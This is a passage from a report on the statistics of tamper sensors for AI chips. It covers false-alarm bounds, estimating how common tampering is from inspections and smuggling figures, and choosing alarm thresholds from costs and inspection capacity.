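They then switched on a cooling fan, still using 20 MHz. The table compares the average of 50 random surface settings with one setting optimised to keep the signal steady while the fan ran.

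| Condition | Random settings: false alarms | Random settings: misses | Optimised setting: false alarms | Optimised setting: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan off | 0% | 23.8% | 0% | 24.8% |
| Fan on, same threshold | 83.4% | 6.9% | 2.4% | 20.0% |
| Fan on, new threshold | 0% | 77.0% | 0% | 22.8% |

With random settings, the moving blades spread out the untampered readings so much that most of them crossed the old threshold. Raising the threshold removed the false alarms, but the sensor then missed three-quarters of the insertions. Changing the threshold only moves the sensor along its ROC curve, exchanging false alarms for missed insertions. The optimised setting produced a better curve because it reduced the noise.

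A tamper sensor calibrated on an idle computer could therefore fail as soon as the computer starts running workloads. Even the optimised setting missed more than a fifth of the insertions. The 2.4% false-alarm rate with the original threshold would mean about 24,000 false alarms a week in the example fleet.

### Electrical measurements and chip fingerprints

Electrical sensing can reveal changes to a circuit board without needing a sealed case. In *PDNPulse*, Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022) measured the power delivery network, which is the wiring and components that carry supply voltage around a board. An added chip changes the network's impedance, or opposition to alternating current, at some frequencies. They probed each board with the power off, plotted its impedance against frequency, and calculated how far the curve lay from those of genuine boards. They suggested setting the threshold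 at a statistical limit, such as the average distance between genuine boards' curves plus three standard deviations.

Most of the tests had a reported detection rate of 100% and no false alarms, but they used few boards. One test used five genuine boards and five with malicious chips added. Another used four computer motherboards from one production line and three from a second line, which stood in for counterfeits. A third used three genuine network adapters and three counterfeits. The largest compared 13 official boards of the Arduino Uno, a popular hobbyist design, with 26 from two other makers.

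The number of comparisons can make these samples look larger than they are. With five genuine and five malicious boards, Zhu and colleagues counted 20 distances between genuine boards, where each pair was counted twice, and 25 between genuine and malicious boards. All 45 distances came from the same ten boards, so one unusual genuine board would affect every comparison that included it.

Zhu and colleagues tested five PYNQ-Z2 development boards after replacing the main chip on two of them with a recycled one. A single threshold failed to separate the altered boards from the untouched ones. Two of the untouched boards had chips made in the 33rd week of 2020, and the third had a chip from the 21st week. One of the altered boards differed less from the first two than this third board did. Zhu and colleagues propose recording several batches and comparing each new board with its nearest matches.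 A regulator who calibrated on only one batch of AI chips might get a false alarm from every chip in the next batch.

Other studies give no error rates. *ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) used sensors on one section of a multi-part chip to look for changes in the neighbouring sections. It tested a single development kit, compared sets of 500 or 1,000 recordings, and treated a *t*-test score above 4.5 as a difference. A *t*-test checks whether two averages differ, and its score grows with the number of recordings even if the separation stays the same. With 500 recordings in each set, a score of 4.5 corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.28 for a single recording. Averaging 500 recordings would separate the two cases far better, but each check would then need 500 recordings.

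Fingerprinting addresses another form of tampering, moving a governed chip and leaving a different one to answer in its place. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) tested a method on 24 Nvidia H200s, which are data-centre AI chips. Many parts of the chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies slightly between chips. The verifier sends a new number, called a seed, to change the race each time, so a substitute chip can't replay an old answer.

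Tee and Happel ran the test ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, which gave 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as the chip's record and matched the other two to the closest record. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100% (98.5% to 100%).

If every misidentification raised an alarm, a 1.2% error rate would produce about 12,000 false alarms a week in the example fleet. The paired-run result is still compatible with an error rate of 1.5%, or 15,000 false alarms a week. In practice, a verifier would check a chip against its own record and need a threshold for how close the match must be. Tee and Happel found that runs on the same chip occasionally differed a lot, which makes that threshold harder to set. They list stability over time, after transport and at different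 temperatures as questions for further work.

Even a very large difference between two devices isn't enough to estimate how similar the closest pair in a large fleet would be. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on how long each part of a graphics chip takes to reach shared memory, but it compares only two cards of the same model. The differences between them had a standard deviation of 12.4 clock cycles, about 2,000 times the measurement noise, and a classifier told the cards apart every time.

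### What "no false alarms observed" proves

Suppose a sensor's true false-alarm rate is *p* per check. The probability of no false alarms in *n* independent checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one false alarm more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

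95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a sensor raises no false alarms in 3,000 checks, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A claim of 1 in 1,000,000 needs about 3 million checks without a false alarm. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use the same rule to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial experienced.

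For very small samples, the exact formula works better than the approximation. Zero false alarms from five genuine boards is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 45%, and zero from 13 boards is compatible with a rate of up to 21%. These bounds are optimistic because they assume the threshold was fixed before anyone measured the boards.

If a tester sets the threshold afterwards at the largest untampered reading, the data can't contain any false alarms, but we can still estimate the future rate. If readings are independent and conditions don't change, the next reading is as likely as any of the previous *n* to be the largest. Its chance of crossing the threshold is therefore 1 in *n* + 1, averaged over possible calibrations. With one untampered reading at each of 250 needle positions, this would be about 1 in 250, or 4,000 false alarms a week in the example fleet. The 3 ÷ *n* bound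 also applies, and gives 1.2%.

In the 3-million-check test, a sensor whose true false-alarm rate is exactly 1 in 1,000,000 would average three false alarms and have only a 5% chance of producing none and passing. One with a true rate of 1 in 10,000,000 would pass 74% of the time. A supplier who wants to demonstrate a given rate this way therefore needs a sensor considerably better than the claim.

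Testing detection takes far fewer trials. If a sensor catches 29 attacks out of 29, we can infer by the same reasoning, with 95% confidence, that its detection rate is at least 90%, provided that the trials are independent and represent the attack in question.

### Readings that are not independent

The example fleet performs 3 million weekly checks in three weeks. A test fleet of 10,000 chips would need nearly six years to perform as many. Checking the test chips hourly would shorten this to under two weeks, but the readings wouldn't be independent trials, because consecutive readings from one chip share its manufacturing quirks, its location and the season.

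The number of independent trials in the data depends on what causes the false alarms. If random electrical noise causes them, hourly readings may be nearly independent. If a badly seated sensor causes them, each chip either has the defect or doesn't, so 3 million readings from 1,000 chips amount to only about 1,000 trials, and the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 3 in 1,000.

Staat and colleagues' ten-day test illustrates the gap. Each averaged reading took about 2.5 seconds, so the test could have collected at most about 346,000 readings. Treating them as independent would give an upper bound of about 1 in 115,000. But the test covered only about 80 cycles of processor load, and with the load cycle as the unit, the upper bound is nearly 4% per cycle. The test also used only one server, and more readings from that server would not show how much servers differ from one another.

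*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical trials, recommends responding to a result of "zero events" by asking how thorough the search was, how many patients took part and for how long. A buyer of tamper sensors can ask the same questions about a test on chips. The test should also count the firmware updates, repairs and hot summers it included.

### Extrapolating beyond the test

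Few suppliers can run millions of independent checks. Others can fit a curve to a smaller number of readings and calculate how often a future reading would cross the threshold. For example, if untampered readings are normally distributed, a threshold three standard deviations above the average gives a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 740. But if the shape of the distribution is unknown, up to 10% of readings could lie above that threshold.

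A small share of unusual readings can make the estimated false-alarm rate far too low. Suppose 99.9% of readings follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the 0.1% taken while a fan is failing have a standard deviation of 3. A tester who missed the second group would set the threshold at 4.75 for a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000,000, but the true rate would be about 58 in 1,000,000. A sample of 1,000 readings would contain only one from the second group on average, and it would probably look ordinary.

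More sophisticated methods fit a separate curve to the largest readings, so they don't assume that the extremes behave like the middle. But they can't account for a fault that never occurred during the test. Staat and colleagues note that a server in the supply chain could meet much wider temperature changes than the one they tested, as well as vibration, shocks and humidity. They expect a designer to allow for these when setting a threshold. Ageing also slowly moves the readings away from the reference, although gradual updates to the reference might compensate.

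A tester can produce some of these conditions deliberately. Heating the chips, replacing their fans and installing firmware updates reveal more about the extremes than another month of routine operation. The tester has to keep these results separate from the routine ones, because faults are far more common in such a test than in service. Combining the two requires the false-alarm rate under each condition and an estimate of how often that condition occurs in service.

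### Attacks missing from the test

Detection rates apply only to the attacks tested. Staat and colleagues used metal needles, and suggest that an attacker might use a plastic needle with a very thin wire, which would leave less metal for the radio to detect. They also found that sensitivity falls close to the walls of the case, which could expose the underside of a circuit board mounted near the bottom. Their set-up may have made other attacks look easier than they are, because the holes were already in the lid and drilling into a running server might itself disturb the signal.

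Shaygan Tabar and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows how the needle changes the radio signal and transmits another signal to cancel the change. The attack worked well when the attacker knew the setting of the reflecting surface. When the setting was secret and the attacker had to use an average correction, the miss rate fell below 10% with a bandwidth of 320 MHz. This defense depends on keeping the setting secret. The simulated attacker could also feed the signal directly into the receiver, which would be hard in practice.

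Zhu and colleagues simulated someone hiding a malicious chip among capacitors, which mask its effect on the power network. Measurements at a single point were at most 52.3% accurate, little better than chance, unless the probe was in the same place as the chip. Measurements between two points on either side of the chip could still find it. They acknowledge that a malicious circuit with its own battery might avoid the power network, though it would be harder to hide from a visual inspection.

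A sensor's average detection rate can hide kinds of attack that it misses. If a sensor catches every example of nine kinds of attack and none of a tenth, a test with equal numbers of each gives a detection rate of 90%, but an attacker who knows about the tenth kind can use it and go undetected.

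## Estimating how common tampering is without past cases

We assumed that the example fleet has ten altered chips in a million, but nobody knows the figure for real chips. A regulator can narrow it down with random inspections, figures from similar kinds of cheating and expert judgement, but the range will probably still span several powers of ten.

### Why there is no record to count

Calculating a tampering rate requires knowing how many chips were examined and how many had been altered. Tamper-evident enclosures for AI chips are still proposals, so they have no record of use. Even a long record would leave out the most successful attackers, because someone who defeats a sensor doesn't appear in its log.

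Company reports wouldn't give a reliable estimate of how common tampering is, even if the Chip Security Act ends up requiring them, because their number would also depend on how hard companies looked. Drug regulators have the same problem with voluntary reports of side effects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cites guidance against using those reports to calculate how common a side effect is.

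A lack of reports is also hard to interpret. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where nobody reports a burglary. The lack of reports is much stronger evidence that burglary is rare if 99% of residents responded than if 10% did.

### Inspecting chips at random

If inspectors open 1,000 randomly chosen chips from the example fleet and find no tampering, the 95% upper bound on the base rate is 3 in 1,000, by the rule of three. The fleet could therefore still contain about 3,000 altered chips.

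If only ten chips in a fleet of one million have been tampered with, a random sample of 1,000 will miss all of them 99% of the time. Inspectors would need to open about 259,000 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one that had been tampered with. Random inspection can therefore rule out widespread tampering at a reasonable cost, but it can't measure tampering as rare as 1 in 100,000.

The bound also depends on how the inspectors choose the chips. If one operator had altered all 10,000 chips in a single data centre, a random sample of 1,000 chips from the whole fleet would almost certainly include some of them. It would be cheaper to visit ten of the fleet's 100 data centres and open 100 chips at each, but the inspectors would then have a 90% chance of not visiting the data centre with the altered chips.

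Operators must not be able to prepare for the inspection either, because an operator who knows the date can move the evidence. The March text of the Chip Security Act refers to "periodic" audits, and Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that this doesn't require random timing or short notice.

Chips that an operator can't present for inspection may affect the estimate more than chips that pass. If ten of the 1,000 are missing and the inspectors count them all as altered, the upper bound rises from about 3,000 altered chips to about 17,000. Large gaps of this kind may already have occurred. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, quotes reporting that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

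### Combining an inspection with prior beliefs

A regulator may have reasons to think tampering is rarer than 3 in 1,000. It can use Bayesian statistics to combine those reasons with the inspection results. Bayesian statisticians often describe uncertainty about a proportion with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and an average of *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

If inspectors find *x* altered chips among *n*, the updated distribution is:

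Beta(*a* + *x*, *b* + *n* − *x*)

The prior's parameters act like counts of altered and unaltered chips that the regulator has already seen. The table shows four priors, each updated with the same result of no altered chips in 1,000. The base rate has a 95% probability of being below the upper bound.

| Prior | What it expresses | Average after inspection, per million | Upper bound, per million |
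|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | All base rates are equally likely | 998 | about 2,990 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | A common alternative, with more weight near 0% and 100% | 500 | about 1,920 |
| Beta(1, 99,999) | A firm belief in about 1 in 100,000 | 9.9 | about 30 |
| Beta(0.01, 9.99) | An average of 1 in 1,000, apparently held loosely | 9.9 | about 3 |

The highest upper bound is about 900 times the lowest, although the inspection was the same. Even priors meant to express ignorance give different bounds. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) found that only two of the common ones, including Beta(1, 1), agree with the rule of three.

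The last prior in the table comes from an example in *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024). Its average is about 1 in 1,000, but before any inspection it puts about 90% probability on base rates below 1 in 1,000,000. A small chance of much higher rates keeps the average up, which is also why the average after the inspection is higher than the 95% bound. A regulator who chooses a prior by its average should therefore check how much probability it puts on other base rates, especially those near zero.

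More inspections normally reduce the prior's influence. *Inferring the success parameter p of a binomial model from small samples* explains that this happens only if the numbers of both outcomes are large compared with the prior's parameters. As long as inspectors find no altered chips, *a* does not change, however many clean chips they open, so the prior still influences the estimate.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn that using the highest bound to avoid arguing about priors can backfire. Assuming a high tampering rate would make each alarm look more convincing. If 3,000 chips in a million were altered, 73% of the alarms from a sensor with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would be true, compared with 0.9% in the example fleet. A regulator who assumed the higher rate out of caution could accuse many innocent owners.

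### Correcting for inspection errors

Inspectors make mistakes too. They might overlook a skilled alteration or mistake a factory repair for tampering. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this in 1978. If *d* and *f* are now the inspection's own detection and false-alarm rates, the share of chips that inspectors flag is *d* × base rate + *f* × (1 − base rate). Solving for the base rate gives:

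estimated base rate = (share flagged − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*)

Suppose an inspection catches 80% of altered chips and wrongly flags 0.2% of unaltered ones. If inspectors flag three chips in 1,000, the estimated share of altered chips is (0.3% − 0.2%) ÷ (80% − 0.2%), or about 0.125%. In a fleet of one million chips, that is about 1,250 altered chips.

If they flag only one, the estimate is −0.125%, which is impossible. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, note that in practice people replace negative estimates with zero. Here zero would mean only that the inspectors flagged fewer chips than the two false positives we would expect, not that the fleet was clean.

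The correction is reliable only if *d* and *f* are estimated well. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier study had found that the test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false positive among 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance came from the small number of uninfected people in the earlier study.

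Flor and colleagues tested a Bayesian alternative that puts Beta distributions on the prevalence and both error rates. It can't produce a negative estimate. In about a million simulated data sets, its 95% intervals contained the true prevalence about 95% of the time, whereas most of the traditional intervals did so too rarely. But the simulations drew the true prevalence uniformly from 0% to 100%, which exactly matches the Bayesian method's uniform prior, so the result is weak evidence about how the method would perform on a fleet with one altered chip in 100,000.

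Applying the correction to the alarms themselves, without inspections, gives an unreliable estimate. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, one sweep of the example fleet produces about 1,009 alarms on average, and from that average the formula correctly gives ten altered chips. But the number of false alarms varies randomly by about 32 from week to week, more than three times the number of true alarms. Averaging over many weeks would reduce this noise, but not the effect of an error in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 1.01 in 1,000, the estimate would be about 21 chips instead of ten.

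Medical researchers faced the same problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they surveyed Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* reports that one reanalysis put prevalence between 0.27% and 3.21%. Another put the test's sensitivity between 64.2% and 91.0%, and its specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate) between 98.8% and 99.8%. The share of positive results that would be correct ranges from 13%, with all three values at the low end, to 94%, with all three at the high end.

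### What smuggling estimates can contribute

Chip smuggling is the closest activity to tampering for which analysts have published detailed estimates. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power.

Epoch AI estimated this figure using two methods. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that left legitimate supply chains, according to indictments and news reports. Epoch AI lowers this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and chips that never reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. This gives a median of about 530,000.

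The second route multiplies the number of vendors in the Chinese resale market by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000. Epoch AI then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This route gives a median of about 700,000 chips.

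The share of diversion that is known is the largest source of uncertainty in the first route. Epoch AI's main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% for this share, with a median of 25%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The difference matters most for the lowest estimates of total diversion, which are 1.25 times the known amount if 80% is known and 1.67 times if 60% is known. If only 10% is known, the total is ten times the known amount. Epoch AI based the median partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), so even this estimate relies partly on data from other fields.

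CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS modelled shell companies that re-export small orders and front companies that pose as cloud providers to place large ones. Epoch AI estimates 169,000 chips for the same year. The two estimates are close, but they aren't independent, because Epoch AI based part of its resale model on the CNAS one.

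New cases could still change these totals considerably. Epoch AI lists about $1.7 billion of missing chips under Megaspeed. In November, El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) repeated a Reuters report of an unproven allegation that a former Megaspeed executive had facilitated at least $7.5 billion of shipments to Chinese companies. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, interviewed in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), compared smuggling to an iceberg and said it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% is hidden.

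These figures count diverted chips rather than altered ones, so none of them is a base rate for tampering. Most of those chips had no governance mechanism worth defeating. To estimate the base rate, an analyst also has to estimate what share of diverted chips someone would alter. If 3% of chips are diverted and smugglers alter one in 1,000 of those, the base rate is 30 in a million. If they alter one in ten, it is 3,000 in a million.

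Smuggling figures don't set an upper limit on how common tampering is, because an operator who never moves a chip might still tamper with the meter that counts its computation. Electricity meters are a closer analogue in this respect, since the customer has the meter and gains from a low reading. Payment terminals are another analogue, although the person who alters one may be a thief rather than its owner.

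An analyst who borrows a rate from either field needs to know how the inspectors chose which devices to open. Suppose a utility with a million meters opens 10,000 that show suspiciously low consumption, and finds that customers have altered 500 of them. The rate is 5% among the inspected meters. Among all meters it is at least 0.05%, and only a random sample of the other 990,000 could show how much higher it is. Even a well-measured rate would need adjustment for AI chips, because altering one probably takes more skill than altering a meter, and the gain could be far larger.

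### Asking experts

Expert judgement can fill some of the remaining gaps. In a structured elicitation, an organiser defines the question precisely, asks each expert separately for a range, lets them compare reasons and then collects revised answers. Asking them separately first keeps a confident expert from influencing the others' initial estimates.

"How many chips will people tamper with?" is hard to answer directly, so the organiser can break it into three parts:

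- Motive: what share of chips belong to someone who would gain from altering them?
- Ability: what share of those owners could do it?
- Expected chance of being caught: what share of the owners with both motive and ability would go ahead, given the risk they think they face?

Each question covers only the owners left after the previous one, because motive and ability often go together. A state that wants to evade a treaty is more likely than the average owner to have a laboratory that can open a chip. Multiplying the probability that such a state has a motive by the probability that an average owner has the ability would make the estimate too low. The third answer also depends on the alarm system, because owners will respond to it.

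Suppose the experts answer each of the three questions with a 90% interval of 1% to 10%. Multiplying the three low ends gives 1 altered chip in a million, and multiplying the three high ends gives 1,000 in a million. But the three answers are unlikely to all be at the same extreme unless their errors are related. If the errors are independent and each interval is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the 90% interval for the product is about 4 to 230 in a million.

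This average can hide very different situations. Ten altered chips in a million could mean that a few owners each alter one or two chips every year, or that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of one operator altering 10,000. In the second case, the fleet almost certainly has no altered chips, but tampering would be disastrous if it happened. The organiser should therefore ask how many chips an attacker would alter at once.

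Experts are well calibrated if their 90% intervals contain the true answer 90% of the time. Experts, like other people, often make these intervals too narrow. Nobody has a confirmed count of altered AI chips to score tampering predictions against, so the 4-to-230 interval above would be untested. The organiser can include questions whose answers will soon be known, such as how many chips will fail attestation next month, and give more weight to experts who answer them well. But skill at predicting routine faults may not carry over to predicting what a hostile government will do.

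Experts may find it easier to judge one particular value than to supply a whole distribution. For samples in which no cases have appeared, *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) proposes asking experts only whether certain "borderline" priors are plausible. A simpler version for chips would start from the base rate at which the decision changes. For a sensor with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, half of the alarms are true when about one chip in 900 has been altered. If every expert thinks tampering is much rarer than that, the regulator can conclude that most alarms are false without settling on an exact base rate.

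### Making decisions with a range

The table gives the share of alarms that are true in one weekly sweep, for base rates from 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 100. The detection rate is 90% throughout.

| Base rate | Altered chips in the fleet | False-alarm rate 1 in 1,000 | False-alarm rate 1 in 100,000 | False-alarm rate 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 on average | 0.009% | 0.9% | 8% |
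| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.09% | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.9% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 8% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 47% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 90% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

Some decisions are the same in every row because they depend only on the number of false alarms, so a regulator can make them without knowing the base rate precisely. For example, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, a regulator shouldn't let a single alarm disable a chip automatically. Each sweep would disable about 1,000 unaltered chips whether the fleet contained one altered chip or 10,000, adding up to about 52,000 wrongful shutdowns a year.

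Changing the base rate also doesn't affect the order in which inspectors examine alarms, provided they have no reason to suspect one owner more than another. It multiplies the odds of tampering by the same factor for every chip, so the chip with the highest likelihood ratio stays at the top of the list. A sensor that reports likelihood ratios lets each regulator apply its own base rate.

Whether one alarm justifies an accusation depends heavily on the base rate of tampering. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the probability that an alarm is true ranges from 0.9% to 99.9% across the rows of the table. If a random sample of 1,000 chips showed no tampering, the bottom row's base rate of 1 in 100 would be very unlikely, because at that rate the sample would almost certainly have included a tampered chip. But a sample of that size would have a 37% chance of finding no tampering at a base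 rate of 1 in 1,000, where 99% of alarms are true, and a 90% chance at 1 in 10,000.

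## Choosing the threshold from costs and inspection capacity

A stricter threshold requires fewer inspections but leaves more altered chips in service. To choose between thresholds, a regulator has to compare the cost of a false alarm with the cost of a miss. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the cheapest threshold for the example fleet produces about eight false alarms for every true one.

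### The cost-minimising rule

Suppose a sensor reading leaves the regulator with a probability *q* that somebody has altered the chip. If the regulator responds, the expected cost is (1 − *q*) × the cost of a false alarm. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *q* × the cost of a miss. Responding is cheaper when:

*q* ÷ (1 − *q*) > cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss

By Bayes' theorem, the odds on the left are the prior odds, *b* ÷ (1 − *b*), multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the reading, where *b* is the base rate. Rearranging gives the rule:

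respond if the likelihood ratio > ((1 − *b*) ÷ *b*) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Purdue University's *Session 19*, a set of lecture notes on detection, derives the same rule by adding up the expected cost over all possible readings and choosing to raise an alarm only where that lowers the total. The result is a likelihood-ratio test, as in the Neyman–Pearson lemma, but the base rate and the costs determine the cut-off.

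The cost of a miss should include only the harm that a response would have prevented. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, do this by subtracting the cost of a detected intrusion from the cost of an undetected one. If inspectors always arrive after the attacker has finished, the two costs are equal and the alarm isn't worth answering at any threshold. In a fleet with weekly checks, a missed tampered chip usually stays in service for another week, so the cost of the miss is a week's harm.

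The cost of a false alarm is also easy to underestimate. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, count both the investigator's time and the slower service users get during an investigation. A chip regulator that counted only its inspectors' wages would leave out the chip owner's losses from downtime and set the threshold too low.

### A worked case

Suppose inspecting an unaltered chip costs $1,000, and an altered chip does $1 million of preventable harm each week it goes undetected. Both figures are invented. If ten chips in a million are altered, the likelihood-ratio threshold is 99,999 ÷ 1,000, or about 100.

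The sensor in this case has a d′ of 6.03, which is about what a 90% detection rate requires at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000,000. If the readings follow normal curves with equal spread, the likelihood ratio reaches a value *L* at this many standard deviations above the unaltered average:

threshold = d′ ÷ 2 + ln(*L*) ÷ d′

For *L* = 100, the threshold is 3.78 standard deviations, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 8 in 100,000 and a detection rate of about 99%. The table compares this threshold (middle row) with four others for one weekly sweep.

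| False-alarm rate per check | Detection rate | False alarms | Altered chips missed, on average | Share of true alarms | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% | 1,000 | 0.02 | 1% | $1,016,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% | 100 | 0.10 | 9% | $204,000 |
| 7.9 in 100,000 | 98.8% | 79 | 0.12 | 11% | $201,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 96.1% | 10 | 0.39 | 49% | $398,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 89.9% | 1 | 1.01 | 90% | $1,010,000 |

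A threshold that produces mostly false alarms can be the right choice when follow-up is cheap and a miss is expensive. The threshold in the bottom row would make most alarms true, but it would cost five times as much as necessary. Each week it would avoid 78 false alarms, saving $78,000, but miss almost one more altered chip, at a cost of nearly $900,000.

The weakest alarms are even less likely than the average alarm to indicate tampering. A chip whose reading barely crosses the best threshold has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of having been altered. It is still worth inspecting, because inspecting 1,000 such chips costs about $1 million and finds one altered chip on average.

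The regulator doesn't need exact inputs. If it sets the likelihood-ratio threshold ten times too high because it has misjudged the base rate or the costs, the weekly cost rises from $201,000 to about $324,000. If it sets the threshold ten times too low, the weekly cost is about $383,000. However, the previous section's range for the base rate spans much more than a factor of ten.

The best threshold also changes once monitoring is under way. If tamperers alter ten more chips a year and the checks soon find them, only about 0.2 altered chips are present at each sweep. This lower base rate raises the best likelihood-ratio threshold from 100 to about 5,000, which cuts false alarms from 79 to about five a week. Even at this threshold, only about 4% of alarms are true.

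### The same rule as a slope

At any point on the ROC curve, the slope equals the likelihood ratio of a reading at that threshold. The total cost is therefore lowest where the slope equals the cut-off from the cost rule, which is 100 in the worked case. There, raising the false-alarm rate by 1 in 100,000 raises the detection rate by 0.1 percentage points. In the example fleet, that adds ten false alarms, which cost $10,000, and catches an average of 0.01 more altered chips, which saves $10,000. Raising the false-alarm rate further would cost more than it saves.

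Ulvila and Gaffney applied the same reasoning to a detector in DARPA's 1998 evaluation, which simulated the network traffic of an Air Force base. The 660,000 sessions included 43 attempted intrusions, a base rate of 6.5 in 100,000. The detector had five settings, and its curve was similar to that of a system from Columbia University. Ulvila and Gaffney assumed that a miss cost 500 times as much as a false alarm.

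The threshold setting with the lowest expected cost had a false-alarm rate of 15 in 100,000 and a detection rate of 72%. Only about 24% of its alarms would be caused by tampering. If one false alarm costs 1 unit, the expected cost per session was 0.009 units, compared with about 0.033 units for ignoring the detector.

They also found that the detector was useful only when the intrusion rate was between two limits. If fewer than about 7 sessions in 100 million were intrusions, the cheapest policy was to ignore every alarm. If more than about 7 in 1,000 were intrusions, the cheapest policy was to treat every session as one, whatever the detector reported. For the same reasons, a chip regulator might switch off a poor sensor in a fleet where tampering is extremely rare, and open every chip in a shipment from a known smuggler.

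### A fixed limit on false alarms

A contract or regulation might cap the false-alarm rate and require the best detection rate possible under the cap. This avoids arguments about the base rate or the harm from a missed tampering, and an auditor can check compliance with the cap using only unaltered chips.

The cap still implies a ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm. With the sensor in the worked case, a limit of 1 in 1,000,000 is the lowest-cost choice only if a miss costs about three times as much as a false alarm. A limit of 1 in 1,000 is the lowest-cost choice only if a miss costs about 64,000 times as much. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), who apply signal detection theory to the philosophy of science, argue that choosing a threshold for accepting a claim requires information about base rates. A regulator that writes a cap into law could at least calculate the cost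 ratio it implies and judge whether that ratio is plausible.

### A fixed number of inspections

An inspectorate may not have enough capacity to use the threshold with the lowest expected cost. Suppose it can make 85 visits a month, or about 20 a week, and each visit covers one chip. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would fill that capacity, with ten false alarms and 9.6 true ones in a sweep of the example fleet. The expected weekly cost at that rate is $398,000, nearly twice the minimum. The lowest-cost threshold would add about 69 false alarms a week. The extra inspections would cost $69,000 but reduce harm by $266,000, so the inspectorate should hire more people if it can do so at that price.

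According to Cárdenas and colleagues, operators who get too many alarms can raise the cost they assign to a false alarm, which raises the best threshold. If they keep raising that cost, the best threshold eventually produces no alarms at all. Cárdenas and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the detector isn't good enough for its environment, and the remedy is more staff or a better detector.

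Even a threshold that fits the average workload will overload the inspectors in some weeks. If alarms average 19.6 a week, more than 20 will arrive in over a third of weeks. Ryu and Rhee, in *Evaluation of intrusion detection systems under a resource constraint*, criticise models of intrusion detection for assuming that a security officer answers every alarm without delay. An altered chip can do more harm when its inspection is late, so the calculation should include the harm caused by delays.

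The inspectorate can avoid a queue by inspecting the 20 chips with the highest likelihood ratios each week, wherever the cut-off falls. This uses the available visits well, but the team would make 20 visits whether tampering affected no chips or 1,000. A sudden rise in tampering would raise the effective threshold just when it should be lower. The inspectorate therefore needs to record how many chips exceeded the cost-based threshold but received no visit.

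*Intrusion Prevention in Information Systems* (Yue and Çakanyildirim, 2007) treats two decisions as one problem: how to set the detector, and whether to investigate an alarm or reject it outright. Making these decisions together for chips would prevent a supplier from choosing a sensitive setting to advertise a high detection rate when the inspectorate would discard most of the resulting alarms.

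### A minimax rule for an unknown base rate

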